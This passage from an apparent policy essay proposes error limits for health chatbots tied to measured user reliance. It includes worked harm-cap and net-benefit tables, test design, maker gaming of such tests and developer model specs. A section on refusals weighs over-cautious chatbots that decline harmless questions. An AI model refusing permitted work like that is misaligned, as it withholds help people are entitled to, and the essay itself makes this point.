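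Makers of general chatbots must still obey consumer law, and they may have to pay compensation after an injury. The AI Act also gives makers of general-purpose models duties such as documenting their models and, for the most capable ones, assessing large-scale risks. But none of these rules requires a maker to show before release that its chatbot recommends safe doses.

Regulators still have good reasons to rely on claims. A maker knows what it has advertised, so it can work out in advance which rules apply and which uses it has to test. It cannot test every use people may find for a general product. Search engines, spreadsheets and encyclopaedias might need approval if common medical use alone made a product a medical device. Companies might then block health questions to avoid the cost, which would most hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

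Tying rules to claims also discourages unsupported ones, since a company that wants to advertise a diagnosis has to produce evidence for it. Parents can then infer from a lawful claim that the product has passed checks that a general chatbot has not. Bold claims may also attract more users, as they did in the experiment on AI clinics, so regulators have a reason to examine those products even if the claims leave *r* unchanged.

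However, the same incentive rewards a company for claiming less without making its product safer, as with the diagnostic apps Daneshjou described. A hospital that tests its assistant and honestly describes it as diagnostic may face more regulation than a competitor that describes the same function vaguely. Some hospitals might respond by dropping both the description and the testing.

The notice users receive may be weaker than the argument assumes. Participants in the trial by Landrum and colleagues found ChatGPT's advice about as credible as an AI nurse's, so the absence of a medical claim may not make people careful. In the experiments with planted errors, *r* was also high for systems without special titles, so the absence of a claim is poor evidence that regulators can safely leave a product unexamined.

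It therefore makes sense for a maker's claims to trigger rules about evidence and advertising, but they are a poor way to decide which products need any check for dangerous errors. The Court of Justice's test of objective function could partly solve this problem if courts allow it to apply when a maker makes no claims. Regulators could then require evidence for the feature that recommends a dose to an individual child, in both the hospital's assistant and the general chatbot. They would still have to separate that feature from general information about medicines, which is difficult when both come from the same text box.

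## How an error limit could depend on measured reliance

A maker can change its claims by rewriting an advertisement, so a regulator might prefer to set the error limit according to how many wrong answers people accept from the finished product. The calculations here illustrate how that could work, using invented harms, benefits and starting limits. They do not come from any law or published standard.

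### A harm cap and a net-benefit test

Let *e* be the share of a system's answers that are wrong, *h* the harm when someone acts on a wrong answer, and *b* the benefit when someone acts on a right one. As before, *r* is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and *a* is the share of right answers that they accept.

A harm cap keeps the expected harm per answer below a fixed level:

*e* × *r* × *h* ≤ cap

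Suppose a regulator allows a system to get 5 per cent of its answers wrong when people accept half of its errors (*r* = 0.5). Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and people act on 25 of them. If *r* rises to 0.9, people will act on about 25 of every 28 wrong answers. To keep the harm the same, the regulator would have to allow only about 28 wrong answers per 1,000, a limit of 2.8 per cent.

A net-benefit test instead requires the system to do at least as much good as harm:

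(1 − *e*) × *a* × *b* ≥ *e* × *r* × *h*

Solving this for *e* gives the error rate at which good and harm are equal:

break-even error rate = 1 / (1 + (*r*/*a*) × (*h*/*b*))

The table assumes that acting on a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as acting on a right one does good.

| *a* | *r* | Limit under the harm cap | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 13.8% |
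| 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 9.1% |

If a grander name raises both *a* and *r* from 0.5 to 0.9, the harm cap tightens but the break-even rate stays at 9.1 per cent, because that rate depends only on the ratio of *r* to *a*. For a system that gets 3 per cent of its answers wrong, people act on 485 right answers and 15 wrong ones in every 1,000 before the change, and on 873 right and 27 wrong after it. With each wrong answer weighted ten times as heavily as a right one, the net benefit rises from 335 to 603, but the system now exceeds the harm cap.

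The harm cap protects people who receive wrong answers and gain nothing from the right answers given to others. The net-benefit test accounts for people who would lose good advice if the maker withdrew the system. A regulator could reasonably require a system to pass both.

The harm cap and the break-even rate can move in opposite directions. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, adding an explanation to a bare answer raised *r* from 0.78 to 0.83 and *a* from 0.67 to 0.78. A harm cap that allowed 5 per cent of bare answers to be wrong would allow only 4.7 per cent of answers with explanations to be wrong, but the break-even rate would rise from 7.9 to 8.6 per cent.

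Supporters of a single standard are right to give severity so much weight, because it usually matters more than reliance. With *a* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.5, the break-even rate is 13.8 per cent if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, and 1.6 per cent if it does a hundred times as much. If people already accept half of a system's errors, even complete trust could only halve the limit under the harm cap, because *r* cannot exceed 1. A regulator would therefore have to sort questions by the harm a wrong answer could do before adjusting for reliance.

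### Following acceptance instead of official appearance

The health workers in Rajasthan, who responded very differently to peer stories and to an official voice, provide some real values of *a* and *r*. The table uses a starting limit of 5 per cent for the neutral chatbot and the earlier assumption that a mistake does ten times as much harm.

| Chatbot | *a* | *r* | Limit under the harm cap | Break-even error rate |
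|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.84 | 0.55 | 5% | 13% |
| Peer story | 0.86 | 0.94 | 2.9% | 8% |
| Health department | 0.90 | 0.08 | 34% | 53% |

The error limit should depend on how often people accept a product's wrong answers, not on how official it sounds. By that measure, the peer-story chatbot would need the strictest limit of the three, although it claimed no official authority. If a regulator set stricter limits for more official-sounding products, the strictest would apply to the health department's chatbot, whose errors the workers nearly always rejected.

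Nobody should release a health chatbot that gets a third of its answers wrong, even if the formula permits it. The *r* of 0.08 is based on so few decisions that the true value could be about 0.25, which would lower the limit under the harm cap to 11 per cent. Regulators could guard against setting the limit too high by using the highest value of *r* that the data reasonably allow. They could also set a ceiling on the error rate for every system that answers the same kind of question, so that a low *r* could never raise the limit above that ceiling, though a high *r* could still lower it.

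### Measuring *r* before release

A good system makes few mistakes, so testers would need a long time to observe how people respond to them. If 2 per cent of answers are wrong, 2,000 people who ask ten questions each will see about 400 errors. Planting one error in each session would produce the same number with 400 people. Either test would measure an *r* of about 0.5 to within 5 percentage points.

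The planted errors should be mistakes the system has made, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. Pharmacists could find them by checking the system's answers to several thousand questions. Testers could then place an error after a run of correct answers, because users of an accurate system are likely to encounter errors that way.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the product, and they should see the screen the maker intends to release, with the same name, logo, links and notices. As in the trials outlined earlier, parents would have the leaflet with them when choosing a dose, and some would choose without the assistant. The testers would correct the error before anyone left.

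The size of the test would affect the limit. If 400 people accept half of the wrong answers, *r* could plausibly be as high as 0.55, and a harm cap that allows a 5 per cent error rate at an *r* of 0.5 would allow about 4.5 per cent. With 100 people, *r* could be as high as 0.6 and the limit would be 4.2 per cent, so makers would have a reason to pay for larger tests.

Most of this can already be done. Wadhwa and colleagues measured both *a* and *r* with working health staff, using mock-ups of an app they might use. They argue that developers should judge such chatbots by whether people follow correct advice and resist wrong advice, rather than by which version people prefer. A developer that looked only at preferences in Rajasthan would have released the peer-story chatbot, which had the highest *r*.

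Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend controlled studies with planted errors to draw calibration curves, which compare how often people rely on answers with how often the answers are right. Suppose the hospital's assistant is right 99 per cent of the time about common medicines and 80 per cent of the time about medicines for premature babies, but parents accept about 90 per cent of its answers on both. The curve would be nearly flat, which would show the hospital that parents could not tell which subject was riskier. The hospital could not learn this from an overall figure for *r*.

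An early answer can influence a parent for the rest of a conversation, so Ibrahim and colleagues would also track how reliance develops from turn to turn, which sources people open, and what they ask next. If people rely heavily on a system and rarely check it, that may be a warning sign even when the system does well on the usual measures.

They also propose judging reliance by its outcome where no answer is clearly right. By this definition, people over-rely if they follow the system and do not get the result they wanted. They under-rely if they ignore the system and fail when only following it would have worked. This could suit career advice, if researchers waited long enough to see the results. It works badly for doses, because a child may recover after twice the correct dose or get worse after the correct one. For questions with a known answer, regulators would do better to keep *r*.

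### What developers and NIST have published

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. Its October 2025 edition gave incorrect medication dosages as an example of an "execution error", in which a model understands the task but makes a mistake (OpenAI, 2025). The remedies included avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. These aims are sensible, but they do not set a limit on how many doses can be wrong.

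That edition did treat some deployments differently. OpenAI promised that people using its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, would have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encouraged companies that build on its models to follow the same principle but did not require it. The promise would therefore have covered a parent using ChatGPT, but not necessarily one using a hospital's assistant built on the same model.

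OpenAI published a later edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, one of the new edition's five values, includes following professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. In a new subsection, OpenAI asks models to "consider context carefully", but context here means evidence of what the user wants, such as earlier conversations, rather than the authority that a product's name suggests.

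Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, so the revision may change little about how a wrong dose is treated. The new edition merges execution errors and misaligned goals into one category, "failures originating with GPT", which he thinks is a mistake. It would make sense for an error limit to separate them too, since a regulator can count wrong doses more easily than wrong goals.

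Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, introduced tests of how well models follow the Spec. These tests can show whether a model expresses doubt when it should, but they cannot measure *r*, which depends on what people do with the answer.

Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's Constitution, calls for the company's model to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions, as GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes. It also treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This principle is useful for a model in conversation, but a regulator could not enforce it as a limit on errors.

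The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses over-reliance more directly, listing it with automation bias among the risks of how people and AI systems interact in its voluntary 2024 profile for generative AI. But under NIST's broader framework for AI risk, each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST recognise parts of the problem, but none of these passages sets a maximum for *e* or *r*.

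### Gaming the test

A limit based on *r* would make fine print less useful to a maker. Dropping the word "clinical" or adding a notice would loosen the limit only if people then accepted fewer wrong answers, which would be of some benefit.

Makers could still manipulate the test. Suppose people accept 70 per cent of a system's typical errors but only 10 per cent of its most obvious ones. If half of the planted errors were obvious, the measured *r* would be 0.4 instead of 0.7, and the limit under the harm cap would be 6.3 per cent instead of 3.6 per cent. A maker could also recruit unusually sceptical participants, or test a version with a large warning and shrink the warning after the test. To prevent this, an independent tester could choose the errors and the participants, and the result could apply only to the version tested.

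A maker might also try to lower *r* by making its product look untrustworthy. That would satisfy a harm cap even if people rejected right answers just as often. It would not help under the net-benefit test, because the break-even rate improves only if *r* falls by a larger proportion than *a*.

### Changes after release

People may check an assistant carefully in its first week and hardly at all after a year. If *r* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, a system with a 4 per cent error rate would go from 20 accepted errors per 1,000 answers to 28, and would exceed a cap of 25 even if the model stayed the same. Updates to the model could also change *e*.

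Testers cannot ethically plant wrong doses in a product that parents are using for real children, but they could repeat the original test with people who have used the product for months. Each result would be valid for only a year or until a major update. The hospital ought to contact people who received an answer that later proved wrong, and it could also ask what they did with that answer. Those reports would be less reliable than an experiment, since some people would not reply or remember, but a sudden rise in accepted errors would justify a new test.

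### Who should answer for *e* and *r*

The developer of a model has the most control over how often it is wrong, while the hospital that deploys it chooses its name and the screen it appears on. The model may have no information about either. As OpenAI explained in the October 2025 edition, a model built into another company's application cannot determine whether there is a separate user. So a developer could not reliably train the model to be more careful whenever parents trust the page it appears on.

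A regulator could cap the product of *e* and *r* for the finished service. Suppose the cap is 25 accepted errors per 1,000 answers and the model gets 4 per cent of answers wrong. The service passes on a plain page where *r* is 0.5, because people accept 20 errors, but fails on a hospital's page where *r* is 0.7, because they accept 28. The hospital could use a more accurate model, stop the assistant from answering the riskiest questions, or put the dosing table above the answer and test whether *r* falls.

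The hospital would need the developer's help, because it cannot choose a suitable model without knowing how often each one is wrong about children's medicines. It would be reasonable to require developers to supply error rates by subject and deployers to measure reliance. Small clinics could not afford a trial with 400 parents, but a supplier could test one standard page for all of them, as long as each clinic used it unchanged.

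### Refusals and over-cautious answers

The easiest way to avoid wrong answers is to answer fewer questions. Suppose one version of the assistant answers all 1,000 questions and gets 4 per cent wrong. Another refuses 400 and gets 1 per cent of the remaining 600 wrong. With *a* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.5, the results would be as follows.

| | Answers everything | Refuses 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 768 | 475 |
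| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 3 |
| Net benefit if a mistake does 10 times the harm | 568 | 445 |
| Net benefit if a mistake does 100 times the harm | −1,232 | 175 |

The cautious version is better if acting on a wrong answer does more than about 17 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Refusing makes sense for a question about a dangerous dose, but refusing to explain how to store the medicine would withhold useful answers for very little safety. A harm cap cannot detect needless refusals, because a system that refused every question would pass. Regulators should therefore ask makers to report how often their systems refuse, and should compare the benefit over all questions, including unanswered ones.

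This comparison assumes that a parent who is refused an answer gets no help elsewhere. Some would ring a pharmacist and get a better answer, and others would guess. A trial could measure how many do each by following what people do after a refusal.

### When people should defer

Both the harm cap and the net-benefit test could reject a system that people ought to follow. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive.

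Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 per cent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent.

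An error rate of 17 per cent is above every limit in the first table. But in 1,000 cases like the hard ones, physicians who always followed the system would get 170 diagnoses wrong, while physicians using references would get 640 wrong.

Selective doubt would not necessarily help either. A physician might accept 80 per cent of the system's right diagnoses and only half of its wrong ones. This physician would be fairly good at telling them apart (*a* − *r* would be 0.3), but would turn 166 right diagnoses into wrong ones and correct at most 85 of the system's errors. Complete deference would produce a higher *r* but more correct diagnoses.

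The net-benefit test fails here because it compares using the system with getting no advice and doing nothing. A fairer test would compare the system's harms and benefits with those of the best help people could otherwise get. A hospital's assistant that is wrong 5 per cent of the time may greatly help a parent who would otherwise guess the dose, but endanger the child of one who would otherwise read the correct dose on the bottle.

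The right comparison for MAI-DxO is also uncertain. EconoTimes notes that Microsoft compared it with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, who might do much better on unusual cases. The cases were simulations, so the scores do not show whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will use the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, which should give a more realistic error rate. To measure *r*, the researchers would also need to show physicians the system's diagnoses, including wrong ones, before the physicians decide.

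### Whether people catch fewer errors as errors become rarer

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because its answers become more convincing. They give this as a reason to measure over-reliance, but they provide no data on how quickly *r* might rise.

The share of a system's errors that people accept could rise as the system becomes more accurate, for two reasons. People may stop checking a system that has nearly always been right, and developers may fix the obvious mistakes first, leaving the subtle ones. The experiment by Jones and colleagues provides some evidence for the first reason. Students who learned that a model had been right four times accepted its next wrong answer far more often than students who learned that it had been wrong four times. But those records are extreme, and most people may not notice the difference between 95 and 99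 per cent accuracy.

Even a large rise in *r* would rarely cancel a large improvement in accuracy. If *e* falls from 5 to 1 per cent while *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accepted errors fall from 25 to 9 per 1,000 answers. If people initially accept half of the errors, more than halving *e* will reduce the number they accept per 1,000 answers, even if they stop catching errors altogether. Total harm could still grow if the remaining errors were more dangerous, or if people asked the system many more questions.

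A small improvement in accuracy is more likely to be outweighed by greater reliance. If *e* fell from 5 to 4 per cent and *r* rose from 0.5 to 0.7, people would act on 28 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers given, up from 25. A regulator that still used the old *r* would calculate 20 and conclude that the product had become safer.

Two experiments could separate the causes. In the first, participants would get 20 answers from the same assistant and learn after each whether it was right. The assistant would make either no mistakes or four in the first 19 answers, and the 20th would give everyone the same wrong dose. With about 390 people in each group, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in *r*. In the second, participants would see wrong answers to similar questions from either an older model or a newer one. They would have no experience of either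 model and would not know which had produced the answers. If they accepted more of the newer model's errors, those errors would have become harder to spot.
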